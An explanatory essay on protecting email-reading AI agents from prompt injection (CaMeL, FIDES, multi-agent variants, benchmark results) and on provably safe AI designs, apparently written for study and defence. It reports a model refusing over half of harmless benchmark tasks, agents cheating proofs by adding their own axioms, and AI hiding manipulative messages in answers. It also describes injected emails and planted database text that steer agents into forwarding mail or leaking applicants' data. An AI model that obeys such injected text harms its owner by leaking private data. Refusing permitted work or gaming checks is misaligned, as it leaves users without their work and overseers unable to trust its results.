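Proofs of non-interference usually make an exception for untrusted text that stops the program from finishing. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, calculate how much this exception can matter. They add up the differences between two inboxes in the probability of each visible outcome, then halve the total. The result is at most the average of the rates at which the agent fails to finish with each inbox, so if those rates are 2% and 4%, it is at most 3 percentage points.

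### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads.

Suppose the owner writes that Ben's last email contains Anna's address, and asks the agent to send her the budget. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the stages that such a request goes through:

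1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model reads the request and writes a short program. The program fetches Ben's last email, has a second model find Anna's address in it, opens the budget and sends it to that address. The privileged model never sees the email.
2. **Read.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the second step, it passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return an address.
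3. **Label.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted. The budget is for company staff only.
4. **Check.** Before it sends anything, the interpreter gives the action and the labels to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the action. The policy here requires every recipient to be someone who may read the attachment.

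If Ben's email also contains an instruction to forward all password-reset messages, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text can influence which planned branch the program takes but can't create a new one.

A subtler attacker could forge an email from Ben that lists an outside address as Anna's. The program would then run as planned, and only the policy would stop it from sending the budget to the attacker.

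### FIDES and simpler designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model choose one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, without a complete plan in advance. But when a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The model can use that name to send the email to Anna without reading it.

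Sometimes an agent's next step depends on what an email says. Suppose the owner asks the agent to create a calendar entry if any of the last three emails proposes a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers only yes or no. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward the owner's mail.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. Secret data can't flow directly into a public output, but an observer might still infer something about that data from which tools the agent uses. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because full non-interference would practically forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

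FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with injections planted in the data. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
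| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against either design with checks. The ordinary agent with checks does badly in most settings because one untrusted message makes its whole conversation untrusted, which blocks most later actions. Hiding the untrusted text avoids much of this loss. Travel is the exception because the policies allow many of its actions even in an untrusted conversation, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the stored values. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

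A developer who needs an agent for only a few purposes can use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The table applies the patterns to email.

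| Pattern | How it could work for email | What a hostile message can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless the owner pastes it into the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any mail | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and returns only "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Get itself wrongly filed as an invoice |
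| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads without any tools | Falsify the value that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify values or change the content of an email |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Mislead the reply, since this pattern protects only against injections in the request |

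### Newer designs

Companies increasingly build agents that delegate work to other agents, and protecting each agent doesn't automatically protect the group. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL without extra policies. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. A coordinating agent got the details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send the summary. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator pasted it into the request along with the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

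Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can request, no hierarchy of two or more such agents has control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a trusted instruction and a set of untrusted values. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

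Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks a plan before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring someone to approve a step before the agent takes it. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks it, and the model writes a new plan.

Garby and colleagues found mistakes in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the owner's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so it stays public even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues built a language for agents that prevents such leaks, and proved non-interference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They checked their proofs with the proof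 assistant Lean, and the proofs cover the actual interpreter that calls the model.

### The price in usefulness

Control-flow integrity limits an agent even without policies, because an agent that plans before it reads can't respond to surprises. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. In the table, "CaMeL" means that each agent ran CaMeL separately.

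| Model | Tasks completed: no protection | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Successful injections: no protection | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and these refusals partly explain its low score. On the tasks it accepted, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% under either kind of protection.

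When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 66.7% without policy checks but only 37.5% with them. Both figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which reports that CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks on AgentDojo "while maintaining comparable task performance". CaMeL also requires developers to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner must write code to process that output without access to it.

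A company could reasonably object to losing this many tasks, especially with a model like GPT-5.5, which resisted every injection in the test without added protection. But the test used a fixed set of injections, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the 0% as general resistance. They cite a large public competition in which people found successful injections against every leading model. The number of lost tasks also seems to be falling, since the two strongest models lost far fewer than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

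Some of the lost tasks are also ones that no secure agent should complete. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies. An agent that does this for any file will pay an attacker who replaces the file. Garby and colleagues' own agent can perform such tasks because its planner can "endorse" chosen data, declaring it trusted before the agent reads it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attempted attacks, and in both of those the attacker had replaced a payment file.

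The objection is stronger for agents that operate a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such work needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With so many branches, an attacker may do real damage just by influencing which one the agent takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which raised a small model's completion rate by 8.6 percentage points, perhaps because a stronger model did the planning. A larger model gained only 2.5 points overall and did worse in some applications, including the email program Thunderbird.

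For a mail-reading agent, protection by design seems worth some failed tasks whenever the agent can send or delete messages, because the owner can finish a failed task by hand but can't undo the leak of an inbox. These figures all come from benchmarks, however, and a company's own mail may be more or less predictable.

### What the proofs leave out

Garby and colleagues prove that if a program contains no endorsements, untrusted inputs can influence only results labelled "untrusted", except that they may also stop the program. This guarantee is about labels, and a mail-reading agent that has it can still fail in several ways.

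An attacker may be able to corrupt the content of an action the agent is allowed to take. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the owner's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the schedule. Under FIDES, a hostile email could cause the agent to send an empty summary. A policy could forbid the agent from sending anything that draws on untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't send summaries.

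The protection fails if the developer labels a source wrongly, leaves a dangerous tool unchecked, or writes a policy that is too loose. If the developer marks all mail from colleagues as trusted, an attacker who steals one colleague's account can defeat the protection. In the budget example, the policy allows any member of staff as a recipient, so an attacker inside the company could still substitute their own address for Anna's.

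CaMeL and FIDES both treat what the owner types as trusted. If the owner pastes in text from an attacker's website, the planner reads any instructions hidden in it as part of the request.

**Owners who approve everything.** Developers often let the owner approve an action that a policy would otherwise block. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An owner who gets 40 approval requests a day will probably stop reading them, and the policy's guarantee depends on the owner's attention. Asking only about rare and serious actions helps, though somebody has to decide which actions qualify.

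### The Binance theft

Few public incidents show what happens when an attacker gains access to a company's own AI tool. In October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they had infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

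People disagree about how much the tool mattered. The day after the theft, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the hackers had used AI. Binance's report of 3 November contradicted them, but according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), it listed "compromised internal AI tooling" as only one of several techniques. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal called the tool the new element of the attack and said the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, did not require a language model.

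ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes the hackers as exploiting a flaw in the tool, but Binance did not say they used prompt injection. They may have instructed the tool directly from the infected computer. CaMeL would not have stopped that, because it would have treated the hackers as the trusted user. Tighter permissions would have helped in either case, since one engineer's AI tool rarely needs control over other engineers' devices.

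### US work on agent hijacking

The US government calls the hostile-email attack "agent hijacking". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran early experiments on how to measure it and concluded that evaluations have to be adaptive. A year later, NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

CAISI has since begun working on agent design as well as testing. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that on 12 January 2026 CAISI asked companies, academics and security specialists how to develop and deploy agents securely. CAISI also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative with the National Science Foundation and other federal partners. ExecutiveGov lists promoting industry-led standards among the initiative's priorities.

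Such a standard could require developers to disclose facts about an agent's design as well as its test scores. For an agent that reads email, the developer could have to list every action the agent can still take after reading a stranger's message, and identify the code that blocks all other actions. An assessor could check that list against the software without predicting what hostile emails will contain.

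## Can the behaviour of a whole AI system be guaranteed?

An assessor could know every action an agent can take after reading a hostile email and still not know how those actions will affect people. Some researchers want a stronger guarantee, a proof that the whole system will act safely in the world whatever an attacker does.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call such proofs the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They point out that even the most intelligent AI can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write software, as long as it also wrote a proof that the software was safe and a simple program checked that proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call software with such a proof proof-carrying code, and they want powerful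 chips to run nothing else. In one of their examples, a terrorist group tries to make a virus with AI's help and spread it using drones. The chips would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would not build the virus without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off.

Their claim that no other path guarantees control is close to true by definition, since they count only a proof as a guarantee. It is much less clear that anyone can produce such proofs for the systems people want to use.

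### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

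Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a water tank 200 cm deep, and decides once a minute whether the valve should be open:

- **World model:** with the valve open, the water rises by at most 3 cm a minute. With the valve closed, it does not rise.
- **Specification:** the water never rises above 200 cm.
- **Verifier:** software lets the AI open the valve only if the water will provably stay within the limit, which means only at 197 cm or below. Otherwise the valve stays closed.

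If the water starts below 200 cm, no sequence of decisions by the AI can make the tank overflow. Like the non-interference proofs for agents, this argument does not depend on the AI's weights, so it holds for a network of any size, even one that an attacker has retrained.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
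|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
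| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Automated red teaming reaches level 4 or 5 on the verifier's scale. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains untested.

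A guarantee of this kind depends on four premises:

1. People can state precisely which outcomes count as harm.
2. They can model the world well enough to tell which actions lead to those outcomes.
3. They can find a proof at a bearable cost.
4. The proof covers the system that people actually run.

### Specifying the harm

The specification for the tank only forbids overflowing. An attacker who controls the AI could keep the valve shut until the town runs out of water, and the guarantee would still hold. Adding a minimum water level to the specification would fix this, but only if the engineer thinks to include it.

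The best defence of the first premise is that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the paper, argues that it only has to define the states a particular system must not enter. These are often easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, for example, even though pedestrians are as hard to define in pixels as stop signs. Some security properties are also easy to write down, such as the requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

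The best objection is that many harms have no such definition. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a neural network. The developer could also use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually accompanies harm, but proxies tend to fail once somebody optimises against them, as an attacker would.

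A dispute about DNA synthesisers shows how a broad specification can change when it has to be made precise. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would make biochemical designs only if they were "provably safe for humans". The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro answered that the idea was a machine that provably can't make any sequence outside a list of safe ones, which a biosafety board, for instance, could draw up.

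That specification is easy to write and to check. But the board now has to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof doesn't help it do so. A researcher who needs a new sequence also has to wait for approval. The guarantee may well be worthwhile, since today's machines lack it, but it is far weaker than a proof that a sequence is harmless.

### Modelling the world

Heavy rain could raise the water in the tank while the valve is closed. The world model rules this out, so the tank would overflow even though the proof is valid.

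The critic Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, argues that all proofs about physical systems have this weakness, because they concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that its software would run as designed, but none that a transistor wouldn't fail or that the landing would succeed. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality.

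In defence, Ammann argues that a model can be inexact and still support a valid guarantee, provided it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. For the tank, they could assume that rain adds at most 1 cm a minute, without predicting the weather. They could then install a drain that removes at least that much and let the AI open the valve only when the water is at 196 cm or below.

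The same method can handle people. The model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every action on the list, including the worst one, which an attacker would choose.

However, excessive caution can block useful products. To rule out dangerous viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the virus if the answer is yes or uncertain. This avoids simulating a whole human body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies and still allow a virus that kills wheat.

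Models can also be wrong in ways that nobody has allowed for. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

> (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If the AI makes one decision a minute and ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. To keep it at 99% for a full day, ε would have to be about seven in a million.

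An attacker who finds a mistake in the model can defeat even that calculation by triggering the mistake on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips can flip bits in the next row, which a proof about the software would not cover.

Ammann recommends a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds favours monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That doesn't follow, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. The monitor can still fail to prevent harm if that harm is the first sign that the model is wrong.

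Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weak because a model that is accurate enough to find one way to carry out a plan may not be accurate enough for a guarantee, which has to cover everything that could happen. People might also be unable to read the model inside such an AI.

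A more distant worry is that new physics could invalidate a proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises this worry about AGI. Ammann avoids much of this problem by limiting the approach to AI not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles.

### Does Rice's theorem rule out the proofs?

Some critics think that the proofs are impossible even in principle. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, partly because of incomputability and unverifiability. The most relevant theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends on what the program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial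 if some programs have it and others don't.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever send an email. For any program P that sends no email, we could write a new program that runs P and then sends an email if P finishes. Checking the new program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

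The theorem rules out procedures that give the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. A program with no instruction that can send anything, for instance, never sends an email. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Developers can also write programs so that their behaviour can be proved, for example by putting a fixed limit on every loop.

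Proof-carrying code takes advantage of this by having the chip check a proof that comes with the program, rather than determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. The chip runs only programs with a valid proof, so it will reject some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them. For a neural network with a fixed number of possible inputs, a computer could in principle try them all, so the obstacle is time and not Rice's theorem.

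Omohundro, by contrast, argues that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. That may be right in practice, but there are exceptions. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and send an email only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it will never send the email, but Kurt Gödel's work implies that no one can prove this from those axioms.

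### Proofs written by AI

Verified software has been rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand, as *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about twenty years of labour. But Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, that verified components such as seL4 withstood a long series of red-team attacks in a US defence project. One of the test systems was a manned helicopter.

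AI has made the search for proofs much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had taken less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed in October. Computers have checked both proofs. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that another company's agents translated 7,654 pages of connected mathematics into about 16 million lines of machine-checked Lean code.

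As with proofs about neural networks, people only have to trust the program that checks such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this program can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

The same methods now work on some real software. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that engineers and AI agents verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol, then 5.3 million more to show that the program's instructions behave as specified. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents can also improve a program's performance and prove the new version correct.

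AI agents don't always succeed in proving that the code they write meets its specifications. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects based on real ones, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write the missing code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, and there were ten that no agent completed. The agents struggled most with properties that involve many parts of a program at once, because they tried to prove each specification separately instead of building up results they could reuse.

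To prevent cheating, Ye and colleagues' software also rejects unapproved axioms and changes to the definitions. An agent that can add its own axioms can assume what it is supposed to prove.

The best remaining objection to the third premise is that these proofs cover ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about", and Ammann largely agrees. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid reasoning about the weights by checking what the AI proposes to do, as in the water tank example. Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and have AI convert what neural networks have learned into ordinary, provable code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. Nobody seems to have managed the conversion for anything like a modern language model.

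### What cheaper proofs leave to people

Even if proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. In one example specification from Ye and colleagues, a bank program asked to create an account that does not exist must produce one with a balance of zero. A program that did this but also deleted everyone else's account would meet the specification. Another specification could forbid the deletion, but someone would have to think of including it.

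Vero lets agents prove that a specification contradicts itself or that the reference code violates it. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but they can't show that a consistent specification has left something out.

Ammann suggests that AI could also help with omissions by searching for surprising behaviour that a draft specification allows and showing it to the people who wrote the draft. For the water tank, it might produce a run in which the valve never opens and the town runs out of water. The engineers would then see the problem, but they would still have to decide how low the water may fall. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

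World models benefit less directly. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing the fluid before that point, but people know this from physics, not from the proof. AI may help scientists build better models faster, but someone still has to compare those models with measurements. Dickson argued that AI would help with proving sooner than with modelling and specification, and progress in 2026 mostly fits that prediction.

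### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson asks how anyone could know that a physical machine has exactly the circuits described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors.

Ammann answers that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, though the hardware must also be trustworthy. The Signal proof closes part of the gap because it covers the compiled program that runs on a phone's processor, not just the source code. A mistake by the compiler, the software that translates source code into that program, therefore can't invalidate the proof. But the proof covers only the encryption library and relies on a mathematical description of the processor. An attacker who controls the phone's operating system can read messages on the screen without breaking any encryption.

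Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require every sufficiently powerful chip to come with its own proofs. Such chips could stop a person from running a dangerous open-weight model on them, but the law would not affect chips that people already own or countries that refuse to adopt it. The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong when one operator wants to protect one system, and much weaker when the goal is to control AI worldwide.

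### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's reply, and asked for a demonstration. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was meant to provide one. The aim under its first director, David Dalrymple, was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should use such AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The programme began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

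The programme has since changed a great deal. In November 2025 it cancelled its plan to train specialised AI for the task. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs.

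ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, making society's software and infrastructure harder to attack. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected, which ended the hope that developers might refrain from releasing dangerous AI openly. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

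ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. ARIA says its call for these projects also invited teams that would attack verified systems, which is a good way to find assumptions missing from the proofs. Another team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, mathematically modelled the processes they described, and begun to test AI tools with companies. This work is useful, but it has not yet produced a powerful AI running under a proof of safe behaviour.

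The new direction is sensible because proofs have quickly become easier to produce, and software is the area where people can most easily write the specifications and models that a proof needs.

### A power-grid controller

Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters of guaranteed safe AI point to closed, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but to general AI to argue that it is necessary. Ammann names electrical grids among the systems that suit the approach, because scientists understand them well.

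Suppose an AI decides which power stations should produce more or less electricity. Engineers can express much of its specification in numbers, such as how far the grid's frequency may stray from 50 Hz and how much current each line may carry. They would also need rules about whom to disconnect in an emergency, or the AI could keep the frequency stable by cutting off a hospital.

The model could include any jump in demand of up to 500 megawatts in a minute. A proof would then cover every such jump, whether a heatwave or an attacker caused it. But an attacker who switched on 200,000 hacked air conditioners of 3 kilowatts each would add 600 megawatts, and the proof would no longer apply. The operator could raise the limit to 1,000 megawatts and pay for more reserve power. Someone would also have to decide how many sensors the model should assume an attacker could falsify.

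According to Ammann's programme plan, directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible. An alternative is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the grid. If that number always falls until the grid reaches a safe state, as a swinging pendulum's energy falls until it comes to rest, the grid is stable. Training can find a suitable function, and a separate program can check it with much less computation.

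Another option is to let the AI act only while a simpler backup controller could still rescue the grid. The verifier checks two steps ahead, and if the AI's next moves would put the grid in a state the backup couldn't rescue it from, the backup takes over immediately. Engineers then have to prove that the backup works from every state in which it might take over, but they don't have to prove anything about the AI's long-term behaviour.

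These methods seem able to provide a useful guarantee for a grid within stated limits on demand, sensors and equipment. The physical applications that ARIA decided not to fund might have tested this.

### A general assistant

For a general assistant, the approach fails at the first premise. If a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take, the world model would have to include the user's body, any other medicines they take, and whether they are telling the truth. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots.

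A developer can still prove things about the software around the assistant, such as which files the assistant can open, but cannot prove that the assistant's advice is harmless. Omohundro would replace the general assistant with AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds replies that such a tool would soon become an agent, because anyone could write a loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer.

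Even a correct solution might contain a hidden message that manipulates its reader. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This might work for a scheduling problem with a single best answer, but an assistant writing a letter of condolence has to choose among many acceptable versions.
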